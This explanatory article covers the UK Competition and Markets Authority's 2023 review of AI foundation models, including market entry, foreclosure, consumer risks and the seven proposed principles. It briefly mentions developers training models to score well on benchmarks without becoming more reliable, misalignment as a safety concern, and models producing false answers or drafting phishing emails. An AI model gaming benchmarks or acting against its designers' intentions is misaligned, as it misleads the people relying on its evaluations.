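# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 review of AI foundation models

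## What was the review, and why did a competition authority open it?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection authority. On 4 May 2023 it opened an initial review of AI foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. On 18 September 2023 it published a 128-page report proposing seven principles for the firms that develop and use these models. The review was a study of a young industry, not an enforcement case, and the CMA did not find that any firm had broken the law.

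The CMA is a government department, but it has no minister at its head and works independently. It covers the whole economy. Under competition law, it can act against cartels and other anti-competitive conduct, review mergers, and investigate entire markets that seem to work badly. It also enforces consumer law on unfair commercial practices and unfair contract terms. Competition and consumer law already applied to AI in 2023. The CMA's September report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), gave the example of a business that sells consumers digital content made with a foundation model. That business must supply content that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, even if another company built the model.

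The CMA's consumer powers were weaker in 2023 than they are now, because it had to take each consumer case to court. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), still a bill when the report appeared, lets the CMA decide for itself whether firms have broken consumer law and fine those that have. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Emma Cochrane (2026), the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, counted 20 investigations under the new regime by mid-October 2026 and more than £11.8 million in fines since April of that year.

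The CMA shares responsibility for AI with other regulators. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that consumer protection law applies to such products, and that the products also have implications for data protection and financial services, which other regulators oversee. A similar division of responsibilities set the limits of the 2023 review.

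### How a foundation model works

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which learn from text, are the best-known kind; others work with images or with several types of data at once. In 2023 most foundation models used the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before training, engineers break the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then learns how likely each token is to appear with others, and which tokens give context to which. In a sentence about swimming across a river to the other bank, the words "swam" and "river" show that "bank" means the side of a river.

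A model's parameters hold what it has learned. They are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the inputs produce the right outputs. Most of the argument about openness concerns one set of these numbers, the weights. An open model, in the report's tables, is one whose weights anyone can obtain, though the licence may restrict their use.

Pre-training comes first and costs the most. Developers train the model on hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of general data, most of which they took from the public web in 2023. Fine-tuning is optional further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. A developer may fine-tune a model on legal documents so that it drafts contracts better, or fine-tune it to behave as users expect. In 2023, developers usually did the latter with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains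 a smaller model to predict those ratings, then uses its predictions to train the larger model.

All of this takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips called accelerators, which carry out many operations in parallel. Ordinary processors are too slow. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and in 2023 Nvidia was their main supplier for AI. The CMA reported that pre-training LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. That is roughly 118 years of work for a single chip. Developers can get compute by building a data centre, using a public supercomputer or renting capacity from a cloud provider. They also need it after training, because the model performs its calculations afresh every time someone uses it.

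The CMA divided this chain into upstream developers, which produce and supply foundation models, and downstream firms, which sell products built on them, such as a chatbot, a search engine or a tool for drafting patents. A downstream firm can run an open model on its own machines or send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. Some companies work at both levels. Google designed its own AI chips, owned data centres, trained models and had announced plans to put generative AI into its search engine. Economists call control of several stages vertical integration, and it accounts for much of the CMA's interest.

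### Why the CMA acted in May 2023

The immediate prompt came from ministers. On 29 March 2023 they published a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), with five principles for AI in every sector:

- safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and its makers should keep its risks under review
- transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions
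- fairness: a system should not discriminate unfairly or undercut anyone's legal rights
- accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life
- contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision

Ministers did not put the principles into law and did not propose a new AI regulator. They asked existing regulators to apply the principles within their own remits, and expected to add a legal duty to "have due regard" to them later, if experience showed a need for one. The CMA had an obvious way in through fairness. Under that heading the government wrote that AI systems should not create unfair market outcomes, and it listed competition and consumer law among the rules that regulators should take into account. (The government's five principles concern AI in general. The seven that the CMA proposed in September concern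 competition and consumer protection in foundation model markets, and the CMA meant them to complement the five.)

Ministers thought it was too early for specific regulatory action on foundation models. They observed that relatively few organisations were developing the models, and that large language models had too many uses to fall neatly within any one regulator's remit. The CMA endorsed the government's non-statutory approach in its formal response of June 2023. An early study that imposed no new rules fitted that approach well.

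The white paper explains why British regulators in general turned to AI that spring, but it explains less well why the CMA picked out foundation models within five weeks. In a strategic update, the CMA (2024) traced its interest to its own 2021 paper on how algorithms can reduce competition and harm consumers, and to its 2022 horizon-scanning exercise, which singled out foundation models as an emerging technology. ChatGPT and its rivals then made the subject urgent. By the launch, established companies were adding the models to search engines and office software, and the CMA's launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), said hundreds of millions of people were starting to use AI chatbots.

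The CMA's own ambitions probably played a part as well. In *CMA Launches Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2023), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb said the review fit the CMA's stated wish to be at the forefront of digital regulation. The firm also pointed to interest among competition authorities abroad. The day before the launch, Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission, had published an article calling for AI regulation.

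The CMA's underlying worry came from recent history. In the foreword to the launch document, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, recalled the rush of new firms and services that came with the internet and the smartphone. They wrote that without clear conditions for competition and protection for consumers, such periods can end in concentrated market power and dissatisfied or harmed customers. In its September report, the CMA named two mechanisms that can together produce a "winner-takes-most" market. Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it, which increases the leader's advantage, and switching barriers discourage customers from moving to a better product. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2023), read the review as arguably an attempt to learn from what the CMA regarded as mistakes over the internet, and over social media in particular.

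The comparison is a good reason to look early, because a regulator that waits until customers are locked in has fewer and cruder remedies. Cardell made the same case in September in the press release *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, where she contrasted early thinking with "waiting for problems to emerge". The comparison is much weaker as a forecast, because in May 2023 the CMA offered no evidence that foundation models shared the network effects of a social network, and in the report it treated this as a question to investigate.

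### What the CMA set out to study, and what it left out

The CMA organised the review around three themes. The first was competition in developing the models. The CMA wanted to know how hard it was for a new firm to obtain data, compute, skilled staff and funding, and whether the technology would unsettle or strengthen the largest companies. It was particularly interested in economies of scale, the cost savings that come with size, because these could push the industry towards a few large developers.

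The second theme was the effect on other markets. The CMA expected foundation models to become part of products such as search engines and productivity software. If firms in those markets could no longer compete without access to a good model, a few private companies that controlled such models could hold back everyone else. The CMA presented this as a risk and did not allege that it was already happening.

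The third was consumer protection. The main risk the CMA named at the launch was false and misleading information. It planned to ask whether firms' practices and incentives were producing accurate and safe models, consistent with their duties under consumer law.

It also listed seven areas on which it did not propose to focus:

- artificial general intelligence and wider questions of AI alignment, beyond those that touch consumer protection
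- effects on jobs
- harmful content and misinformation under the forthcoming online safety regime, where no transaction is involved
- compliance with intellectual property law, and effects on rights holders, publishers and other creators
- data protection and privacy
- extra public investment in cloud infrastructure for academic and non-profit research
- a detailed assessment of the supply of semiconductors and advanced chips

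In the September report, "alignment" usually means fine-tuning that brings a model's behaviour closer to what users expect. The CMA examined the data and cost this involves, but excluded the larger question of whether advanced AI will act in line with human intentions and values.

The CMA excluded these subjects because it considered other authorities or the government better placed to deal with them. That reason is persuasive for data protection, which has its own regulator, and for employment, but less so for chips. Whether developers depend too heavily on one supplier of accelerators is clearly a competition question, and the CMA could not avoid it altogether. It noted Nvidia's lead, the difficulty rivals reportedly had in competing, and a shortage of the relevant chips, but it did not study how that supply works.

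Copyright was just as hard to keep out of the review, because developers need high-quality data and much of it belongs to someone. The CMA acknowledged that strong intellectual property rights can raise costs for new entrants in the short run but reward the investment that produces new work in the longer run. It left others to decide how to balance these effects, noting that the government had asked the Intellectual Property Office to develop a code of practice.

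### How it gathered evidence

The official dates, from the CMA's case page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | CMA launches the review and invites comments |
| 2 June 2023 | Deadline for submissions |
| 18 September 2023 | CMA publishes its report and proposed principles |
| 11 April 2024 | CMA publishes an update paper with final principles |
| 16 April 2024 | CMA publishes a technical update report |

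The CMA began by inviting submissions from anyone with an interest. They had just over four weeks to email one, with a description of their background and their stake in the subject. The CMA also planned to send short information requests to AI laboratories, suppliers of compute and data, researchers, investors and business customers, and to meet the most important parties individually. It planned to draw on existing research too, a large and fast-moving technical literature.

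By September the CMA had engaged with more than 70 stakeholders: developers of foundation models, businesses that deploy them, consumer and industry organisations, and academics. That is a respectable number for a review of about four and a half months, but it is hard to judge how balanced the group was because the CMA gave no breakdown.

Outsiders also cannot easily check what the 70 contributed. The CMA had announced at the start that it did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence on its website, though it might use the material in its report. It has legal reasons to be cautious, because before publishing it must consider whether disclosure would seriously harm a firm's legitimate business interests. As a result, the report mostly refers to its sources as "a number of stakeholders" or "one stakeholder". For example, whether user feedback gives established firms an edge matters a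 good deal to the first theme. The CMA reported that one company with a large user base had not yet seen diminishing returns from such feedback, but readers cannot judge how far to rely on this without knowing the company's name or its method.

The CMA also had little hard data for its survey of the industry. It took its list of models from Stanford University and its funding totals largely from Crunchbase, a business database, and many of the performance scores came from the developers themselves. It found no systematic data on usage, user numbers or revenue, so it could not establish which models led the market.

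The CMA did not formally define any market either. It stated this in a footnote and said it used "markets" only in the plain English sense. To define a market in competition law, an authority works out which products customers treat as substitutes, and so which firms constrain one another. Assessments of market share and market power usually depend on that definition. The report's references to a firm's strong position are therefore descriptions, without the legal consequences of a finding of dominance.

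At the same time, Ofcom, the communications regulator, was conducting a formal market study of a neighbouring industry, cloud services. It had provisionally identified practices that made it harder for customers to switch supplier, was particularly concerned about Amazon and Microsoft, and proposed to refer the market to the CMA. Such a reference obliges the CMA to determine whether competition is suffering and, if so, what remedies to impose. The foundation models review could lead only to principles, guidance, recommendations or a decision to investigate further.

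Firms still had reason to take the review seriously, because the CMA had warned that it might use the information they supplied to exercise its competition or consumer powers. The CMA's tone also hardened. "When we started this work, we were curious," Cardell said in its April 2024 press release. "Now, we have real concerns." The CMA identified three risks to competition and set out plans for further action.

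## What did the report find about competition and consumers?

The market the CMA surveyed in mid-2023 was young and fairly open, but the CMA did not know whether it would stay open. Dozens of organisations were developing models, investors were backing new ones, and businesses that used the models could switch suppliers fairly easily.

### What a developer needs

Data was not yet a serious obstacle to new developers. Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI had pre-trained LLaMA, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion entirely on freely available material. But some researchers thought developers could use up the stock of high-quality public text within three years, and websites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had reportedly started to charge more for their data. Companies with a search engine had an advantage because website owners want to appear in search results, so they are less likely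 to block a search engine's crawler. A search index also already separates useful pages from junk. One stakeholder told the CMA that cleaning ordinary web data to the same standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers can also train on text that other models generate, but two studies had found that this can introduce defects that build up from one model to the next.

Computing power looked harder to get. A developer without its own data centre could rent chips at the standard rate, with no guarantee that any would be available. A one- or three-year contract was cheaper but could mean waiting six to nine months. The best option was a partnership with one of the three main cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), because partners got priority and lower prices. Only a few developers had managed this, and some stakeholders called such a partnership "critically important".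 None of the three providers offered Nvidia's A100 chips in the UK, which was also a problem for anyone training on sensitive data that could not leave the country.

Skilled staff were also scarce, because people learn to pre-train large models by working with large clusters of chips, which few employers own. Companies hired 65% of new AI PhDs in 2021, up from 41% in 2011, and universities could not match their salaries.

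Funding was easier to obtain. Mistral AI, a French start-up, raised $113 million when it was four weeks old. The CMA took this and similar deals as evidence that smaller firms could get funding, though it was unsure how much the funding would help them in the long run. But the largest sums went to OpenAI, which had raised $11.3 billion, and Anthropic, which had raised $1.5 billion, with Microsoft and Google respectively among their main backers. Both investors also sold compute and developed their own models, so a start-up that took their money could end up depending on a competitor.

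### Why cheap fine-tuning still depends on expensive pre-training

The CMA collected estimates of what each stage of training costs:

| Model | Stage | Estimated compute or training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 530 billion parameters) | Pre-training | $100 million |
| LLaMA (Meta, 65 billion parameters) | Pre-training | $4 million |
| Alpaca | Fine-tuning | $600 |
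| Vicuna-13B | Fine-tuning | $300 |
| Koala | Fine-tuning | $100 |

The $100 million figure is probably too high. It comes from a 2021 Hugging Face blog post, *Large Language Models*, which added up the price of the hundreds of servers, the networking and the hosting needed to repeat the work. A buyer could use those servers afterwards to train other models. In its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) instead used hardware and training time to estimate that training the same model cost $11.35 million, about a ninth as much. All such figures are rough. The research group Epoch AI warned in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates.

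Even at the lower figure, pre-training costs thousands of times more than fine-tuning. It seems that a small firm can skip pre-training only if someone else has already paid for it. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala are all fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. Fine-tuning changed how the model answered, but nearly everything it had learned about language came from Meta's pre-training. If Meta had kept the weights to itself, the developers of these three models would have needed another pre-trained model.

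Release terms also limit how companies can use a model. Meta licensed the original LLaMA for research only, so a company could not sell a product built on it. Its successor, Llama 2, allowed commercial use but excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Vicuna also depended on OpenAI, because its makers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. The makers reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but developers had no agreed way to measure quality.

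The CMA counted 160 foundation models. It classed 68 as open and 60 as closed, meaning the developer kept them entirely in-house. Another 31 had limited access, usually through a paid connection to the developer's servers, and the CMA left one, an audio model called Bark, unclassified. These counts are weak evidence of market share because a research prototype counts as much as GPT-4. Google had the most models, 38, but 28 were closed and some were already obsolete. For example, it had replaced LaMDA with PaLM 2 in its Bard chatbot. The CMA could not find the figures on users or revenue that it would have needed to measure market share.

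### Three uncertainties and what happened next

The CMA listed 16 uncertainties across its three themes and considered how each might turn out well or badly for competition and consumers. It did not try to predict how the market would develop, and it called the outcomes for model development "stylised". This approach is useful for deciding what to monitor, but less useful as a forecast because the CMA did not say which outcomes it thought likely.

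One uncertainty was whether models would keep getting larger. Researchers had found that performance improves fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, a pattern called scaling laws. If this pattern continued and customers wanted the best performance, only firms with enormous computing resources could compete. It would be better for competition if smaller models proved good enough. Developers already had ways to shrink models, such as storing each parameter less precisely or training a small model to imitate a large one.

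The first evidence after the report suggested that training costs were rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) estimates that OpenAI used $78 million of compute to train GPT-4 and that Google used $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The highest estimate in the previous year's edition was $11.35 million, for Megatron-Turing. The cost of training a frontier model therefore rose steeply, but these figures do not show how much of the increase was due to larger models and how much to more training data.

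The CMA was also unsure whether developers would need proprietary data once they had used up the data on the public web. If they did, it would be better for competition if many data owners sold to any developer on fair terms than if the most useful data belonged to a few companies that already developed models. One example was Google's ownership of YouTube, though the CMA acknowledged that claims about YouTube's value for training were speculative.

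By September 2023 a market in training data had begun to form, and OpenAI had signed agreements with the Associated Press and the picture library Shutterstock. Getty Images was suing Stability AI, and two authors were suing OpenAI, over the use of their copyrighted work in training. The CMA pointed out that victories for the rights holders could make training data scarcer or more expensive, which would help companies that already owned a lot of it. Stricter copyright enforcement might therefore strengthen the largest technology companies as well as protect creators.

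The CMA also asked whether open models would remain important in the market. These models give businesses an alternative to paying a large developer, but someone has to fund the pre-training and give the result away. One prominent contributor told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models. The US Federal Trade Commission warned of "open first, closed later" tactics, in which a firm attracts users with an open product and restricts it once they depend on it.

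Developers kept releasing open models in the short run. Stanford HAI counted 149 foundation models released in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022, and classed 65.7% of them as open-source, up from 44.4%. But these counts, like the CMA's own, do not show whether the best open models could compete with the best closed ones, which was the CMA's main doubt.

### Competition in products that use the models

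Downstream businesses had plenty of choice in how they used foundation models in 2023. The CMA cited Boston Consulting Group estimates that building a cutting-edge model cost at least $50 million to $90 million, while adapting someone else's for a related task could cost as little as $10,000. Bloomberg built its own model for finance, while Duolingo paid for access to OpenAI's. A business could also write a plug-in, a piece of software that connects its service to a chatbot, as the restaurant-booking company OpenTable did for ChatGPT.

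Stakeholders said that businesses could switch between these options fairly easily, and that firms offering plug-ins could multi-home by supplying several chatbots at once. The CMA regarded the ability to switch and multi-home as one of the most important drivers of competition. If customers can leave easily, a developer that raises its prices or neglects quality will lose them, so competition between developers keeps costs down for the firms that use their models.

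An AI assistant becomes more useful as it learns someone's writing style and preferences, so consumers might find it harder to switch to a rival, where they may have to start again. ChatGPT users could already download their conversation history, but the CMA did not know whether other services could use it. Default settings also influence what people choose, and companies such as Microsoft and Google could add AI features to software that millions of people already had.

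The CMA used search as a case study because a new technology was challenging a company with long-standing market power. Microsoft had relaunched its Bing search engine in February 2023 with a model from OpenAI. Google was testing AI-written answers in its search engine and had launched Bard separately. Start-ups such as Perplexity and You.com offered chatbots that searched the web. Another start-up, Neeva, had already left the market.

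Stakeholders disagreed about how AI would affect Google. ChatGPT might draw users away, though one stakeholder thought that would "take a long time" because ChatGPT made so many errors. Another expected that AI features would be only one of many things a search company needs, and argued that Google's control of default settings and its store of data would still prevent rivals from catching up. The CMA could not say whether chatbots would replace search engines or complement them.

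Competition depends heavily on data feedback effects, in which a company with more users learns faster, improves its product and attracts still more users. These effects are likely in search, because an answer that helps one person will probably help the next person with a similar question. They should be weaker where each customer's needs are very specific. Two stakeholders doubted that they mattered much in practice, because developers had to review user feedback before training on it and mostly used it to identify general problems. The CMA reached no conclusion, but said the effects could become much stronger if developers could feed user data back into their models automatically and in real time.

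### When would a supplier shut out a rival?

A vertically integrated company may supply its own competitors. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and used OpenAI's models in Bing, which competed with ChatGPT. Such arrangements can help competition, as OpenAI gained compute and money that few start-ups could obtain. They can also give a supplier a reason to favour its own products, and the CMA was concerned that this could lead to foreclosure.

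Under the CMA's test, a supplier has an incentive to foreclose if it stands to make more profit by trying to monopolise the downstream market than by licensing its model. In an invented example, a developer runs an app and also makes £10 million a year in profit by licensing its model to a rival app. If it cut the rival off, it would lose the £10 million, but some of the rival's customers would move to its own app.

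- If those customers brought in £6 million a year in extra profit, the developer would be £4 million worse off. It has no incentive to cut the rival off.
- If they brought in £15 million, it would be £5 million better off, and the incentive exists.

The developer must also be able to foreclose its rival. If the rival can quickly switch to another model that is just as good, its customers have no reason to leave, and the developer loses its £10 million for little or no gain. Good alternatives therefore protect downstream firms even from a supplier that wants to harm them, which is why the findings on switching matter.

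The CMA could not apply the test to real companies because most were still working out how to make money from their models. In its discussion of training data, it cited press reports that Microsoft had raised the price of access to Bing's search index and told rival chatbot companies to stop using its data. This episode resembles the problem, but the CMA did not analyse it as possible foreclosure. That was a missed opportunity, since a rival search chatbot would struggle to replace a search index.

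### False answers, fraud and hidden advertising

The consumer chapter concentrates on hallucinations. The CMA used the word both for output that does not match the text a user supplied and for output that does not match the facts. When researchers asked GPT-4 to summarise some medical notes, it added a body mass index that did not appear in them. When they asked about a McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave the wrong gate. An answer to an open question is harder to verify than a summary, which a user can check against the original.

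The evidence on how often models gave false information was mixed. One group of researchers estimated that ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in response to about 11.4% of queries. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was more accurate than earlier versions, but NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that GPT-4 repeated more false narratives than GPT-3.5 when testers tried to draw them out. Both results can be true because a model can make fewer mistakes on average and still be easier to misuse.

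The CMA was also concerned about fraud, where the evidence was stronger for phishing than for fake reviews. In phishing, criminals send messages that trick people into handing over money or personal information. An expert testing GPT-4 for OpenAI had used it to draft targeted emails to a company's employees, and other research found that such emails were hard to detect and often worked. Models could also make fake reviews cheaper and more convincing, but the CMA did not know whether fraudsters would use them this way. Many existing defences might still be effective because they limit how many accounts someone can create and do not examine the text.

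Hidden advertising was mostly a future risk. The CMA knew of no provider that was using advertising to shape its model's answers, though Microsoft was exploring how to place adverts in Bing's chat feature. Advertisers must already make paid content clearly recognisable. An unlabelled paid recommendation could be particularly hard to spot in a chatbot, which often gives a single answer instead of a search engine's page of links.

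All of these risks are greater when people trust the output too much. In a nationally representative survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 26% of people in the UK said they had used generative AI. Of those users, 43% wrongly believed that it always produced factually correct answers, compared with 19% of all respondents, and 38% believed it was unbiased. The survey could not show whether using the tools made people trust them more or whether people who already trusted them were more likely to use them.

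Bard, Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude all warned users that their answers could be wrong. The CMA thought disclosure could help but found little research on whether such notices improve people's understanding. There is good reason to doubt that they do, since people tend to defer to automated advice and may mistake a confident style for accuracy. OpenAI had suggested that a model could become more dangerous as it became more truthful, because users who rarely see mistakes stop checking for them.

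### Technical remedies and redress

If warnings are unreliable, reducing the number of errors matters more. By 2023, developers had several ways to do this. One was retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and bases its answer on them. The software company Intercom let its customers restrict a support chatbot to material they had approved, which works well when the range of questions is narrow. For more general use, Google DeepMind trained a model, GopherCite, to support its claims with quotations and to decline to answer when it could not find any. Other researchers had improved results by having a model check its own answers, but the CMA did not know whether this would work across different subjects.

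Watermarking addresses a different problem. People often cannot tell whether a machine produced something. A watermark is a label embedded in the content itself, so it remains when someone copies and shares the file. Developers had started to add watermarks to images. Text is harder to watermark because anyone can copy the words without the label. OpenAI had recently withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was not accurate enough.

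The CMA concluded that these methods could reduce hallucinations but were unlikely to eliminate them. It still wrote that foundation models "must not produce false or misleading outputs to consumers", a standard no developer could meet if its technical assessment was right. More practically, it then said that where errors are inherent in the technology, firms should do all they can to address them and prevent harm.

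Competition could encourage firms to do this, but only if customers can tell which models are more accurate. The CMA therefore wanted better benchmarks and thought independent auditors and academics might need access to models to develop these benchmarks. It also recognised that developers might train their models to score well on a benchmark without making them more reliable in general.

Some consumers will still be harmed, and it may be unclear who should compensate them. When a shop's chatbot misdescribes a product, for example, one company may have pre-trained the model, another may have fine-tuned it, and the shop may have supplied the product information. Each can blame the others, and the customer has no way to find out which of them caused the mistake. Researchers call this the "many hands" problem. The CMA saw a risk to fairness, and also a risk that firms would spend less on preventing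 errors if they did not expect to be held responsible for their part in them.

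## What do the seven principles ask of firms, and what force do they have?

The seven principles in chapter 7 of the report were not binding. Some repeat duties that firms already had under competition and consumer law. Others describe a healthy market without making any particular firm responsible for creating it.

### Where the principles come from

Each of the report's three evidence chapters ends with a list of conditions under which the CMA thinks the market is more likely to turn out well. Most of the 14 conditions reappear in the principles. The table gives the short wording of each principle from the CMA's press release, and the right-hand column lists the conditions closest to it. "FM" stands for foundation model, and a deployer is a firm that uses a model in a product.

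| Principle | CMA's short wording | Conditions it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | "FM developers and deployers are accountable for outputs provided to consumers" | A way to allocate responsibility; safeguards against people who misuse models |
| Access | "ongoing ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions" | Data, compute, capital and expertise on fair terms; continuing challenge to early leaders |
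| Diversity | "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed" | A range of models, including open, closed and cutting-edge ones |
| Choice | "sufficient choice for businesses so they can decide how to use FMs" | Several ways for a business to adopt a model |
| Flexibility | "having the flexibility to switch and/or use multiple FMs according to need" | Models and systems that work together; data that consumers can take with them |
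| Fair dealing | "no anti-competitive conduct including anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling" | The same ban; enough competition to offset data feedback effects and head starts |
| Transparency | "information about the risks and limitations of FM-generated content" | Consumers who know when a model produced something and how far to trust it; developers who inform their business customers |

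The law firm summary Burness Paull's *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models* places access and diversity under model development; choice, flexibility and fair dealing under the use of models in other markets; and transparency under use by consumers. Another law firm's note, Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* (2023), describes accountability as an overarching principle for all three groups.

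One of the consumer chapter's conditions is that firms should face competitive pressure to make their models more accurate. This condition has no principle of its own, but the CMA expected the principles to produce that pressure.

### One writing assistant, seven principles

The report mentions Notion, a text editor that was trying to stand out through a built-in AI writing assistant while Google and Microsoft added similar features to their office software. If a start-up in the same business pays for access to a large company's model, and that company also sells a writing assistant in its office suite, the start-up's supplier is also its rival.

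**Access** affects the start-up only indirectly, because it is buying a finished model. The principle matters more to the other developers the start-up might turn to, who need data, compute, staff and money. The CMA worried that established companies could keep these from them. If the supplier also ran a cloud business, it would breach the principle by refusing to rent chips to competing developers to protect its own model, but it could still charge them a fair commercial price.

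**Diversity** addresses the risk that only a small group of firms will develop models, and that those models will be similar. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) says businesses should not have to adopt models that "overfit" their needs, meaning models more capable, and often more expensive, than the task requires. A start-up that mostly corrects grammar, for example, may not need the most powerful model on the market. A developer that releases a small open model for editing text adds to diversity, but keeping a model closed does not breach the principle, which expressly includes closed models. Because diversity is a feature of the whole market, it is hard to say what the principle requires of any one firm.

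**Choice** concerns the ways a business can get a model, from building its own to writing a plug-in. The supplier would narrow the start-up's choice if it withdrew ordinary paid access and allowed other writing tools only as plug-ins inside its own assistant. The start-up would then have to reach its customers through a competitor's product. Adobe was already partly in this position in 2023, because Microsoft hosted an Adobe plug-in for Bing's chatbot while competing with Adobe in productivity software.

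**Flexibility** means that the start-up can switch models or use several after that first decision. It might send simple corrections to a cheap model and long drafts to the supplier's, or leave the supplier altogether if prices rose. A contract that forbade it to use any other model would breach the principle. The start-up has obligations too. It would lock in its own customers if it learned how they like to write and then refused to let them take that data to another service.

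The principles of choice and flexibility overlap heavily. A business that could pick from five models last year has little choice today if it signed a three-year exclusive contract, and a right to switch is of little use when only one model is good enough.

**Fair dealing** is the principle that most directly addresses the supplier's power over the start-up. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own product, for example by giving the in-house assistant a new model six months before the start-up can buy it. Tying means making customers who want one product take another as well, and bundling means selling products together. The CMA's principle covers these practices only where they are anti-competitive. If the supplier adds its assistant to its office suite at no extra charge, customers gain a useful feature and the start-up may lose sales. Whether that is anti-competitive depends on how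 much market power the supplier has and whether rivals can still compete.

**Transparency** requires information to pass down the chain. The supplier should tell the start-up what it knows about the model's weaknesses, such as a tendency to invent quotations. The start-up should tell its users that a model wrote the text and that they need to check it. Such notices are hard to make effective, even though they are easy to give. The CMA cited a 2023 Stanford index in which developers scored an average of 85% for making clear to users that they were dealing with a foundation model, but also an Office for National Statistics survey in which only 17% of adults said they could often recognise when they were using AI.

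**Accountability** matters when the assistant gets something wrong. Say it writes a product description for an online seller and makes up a safety certificate. The CMA's later answer was that each firm should take responsibility for the part it controls:

- If one company trains the model and sells the assistant, it controls the whole process and has nobody else to blame.
- If the start-up pays for access to the supplier's model, the supplier answers for pre-training and for what it disclosed. The start-up answers for any fine-tuning data it added and for how it uses the model.
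- If the start-up downloads an open model, the original developer can document how it trained the model but has little control over later changes. More of the responsibility passes to the start-up.

This is a sensible starting point, but it does not solve the "many hands" problem, because often nobody can tell which firm's part produced the made-up certificate.

Open models also create tension between the principles of accountability and diversity. An open release gives the start-up an alternative to its rival's model, but the developer can no longer monitor how people use it, and someone with bad intentions can remove its safety features. One developer made this argument to the CMA. Another stakeholder replied that open documentation lets outsiders examine a model and report its faults. Both points are right. The CMA kept both principles and did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

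### What the law already required

In the review's closing chapter, the CMA said it did not see the principles as "the finished article" and would seek views on them in the UK, the US and elsewhere. A firm that ignored them faced no penalty for that alone. The law firm Clifford Chance's article *Competition and Markets Authority publishes report on AI Foundation Models* pointed out that the CMA planned no further regulation for the time being.

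Existing law applied to the writing assistant anyway. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits anti-competitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the start-up would owe its customers duties on the quality of digital content, which it could not exclude by contract. The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 prohibited unfair commercial practices, including for free products.

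Those regulations could also apply to the supplier, even if it never dealt with the start-up's customers. The CMA cited a 2012 case in which a court held Scottish and Southern Energy liable for a sales script that broke the rules. The company had helped to produce the script, though a subsidiary's staff used it on consumers. Similarly, a developer that helped a deployer mislead consumers might be liable, but the CMA said this would depend on the facts.

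The fair dealing principle added the least, since it mostly restated competition law. Its wording is broader, though, because the law on abuse of market power applies only to dominant firms. The transparency and accountability principles went further than existing law. Consumer law already prohibited misleading practices, but it did not generally require firms to label AI-generated text or fully explain a model's limitations to business customers.

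The principles of access, diversity, choice and flexibility had the weakest basis in existing law. A company can normally choose whom it supplies and on what terms. Competition law restricts that choice only in particular circumstances, such as when a dominant firm withholds something its rivals cannot do without. If the start-up's supplier was not dominant, it could probably ignore the principles and cut off access to its model without breaking the law.

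The principles could still influence firms, because the CMA said they would inform its approach, including under the powers it expected from the DMCC Act. It also listed developments that could undermine the principles, such as harmful mergers, restrictions on switching, and ecosystems that limit choice. It urged firms planning a merger that might fall within its jurisdiction to contact it. A company could read these statements as a guide to what the CMA would examine first.

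### Safety rules and competition

The report covers AI safety only briefly. The CMA named four concerns: misuse, misinformation, bias, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its designers' intentions or human values. It thought enforcing consumer law would help with some of them. But it accepted that competition might not lead firms to invest enough in safety, and that wider regulation might then be necessary.

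This was a notable concession from a competition authority. Firms compete on what customers can see and will pay for. A buyer of the writing assistant would notice if it was slow, but not if the underlying model could help a stranger write convincing scam emails. That misuse harms other people, so customers have little reason to reward a developer for preventing it.

Regulation can also harm competition. The CMA warned that excessive burdens could make markets more concentrated and become "a significant barrier to entry". Unlike a large developer, a start-up cannot spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers. Open models make the problem harder, since they help competition but are easier to misuse. The CMA said regulation might have to find the right balance, but did not propose one. As an interim step, it recommended investing in people and institutions able to study the models,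 and finding ways for regulators to audit them.

Safety work can also bring competitors together. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared best practice. The CMA welcomed industry action on safety, and elsewhere in the same chapter it warned competitors to ensure that any cooperation complied with competition law. It did not discuss how far rivals could go in agreeing on safety measures, such as jointly delaying a new model, though such guidance would have been useful.

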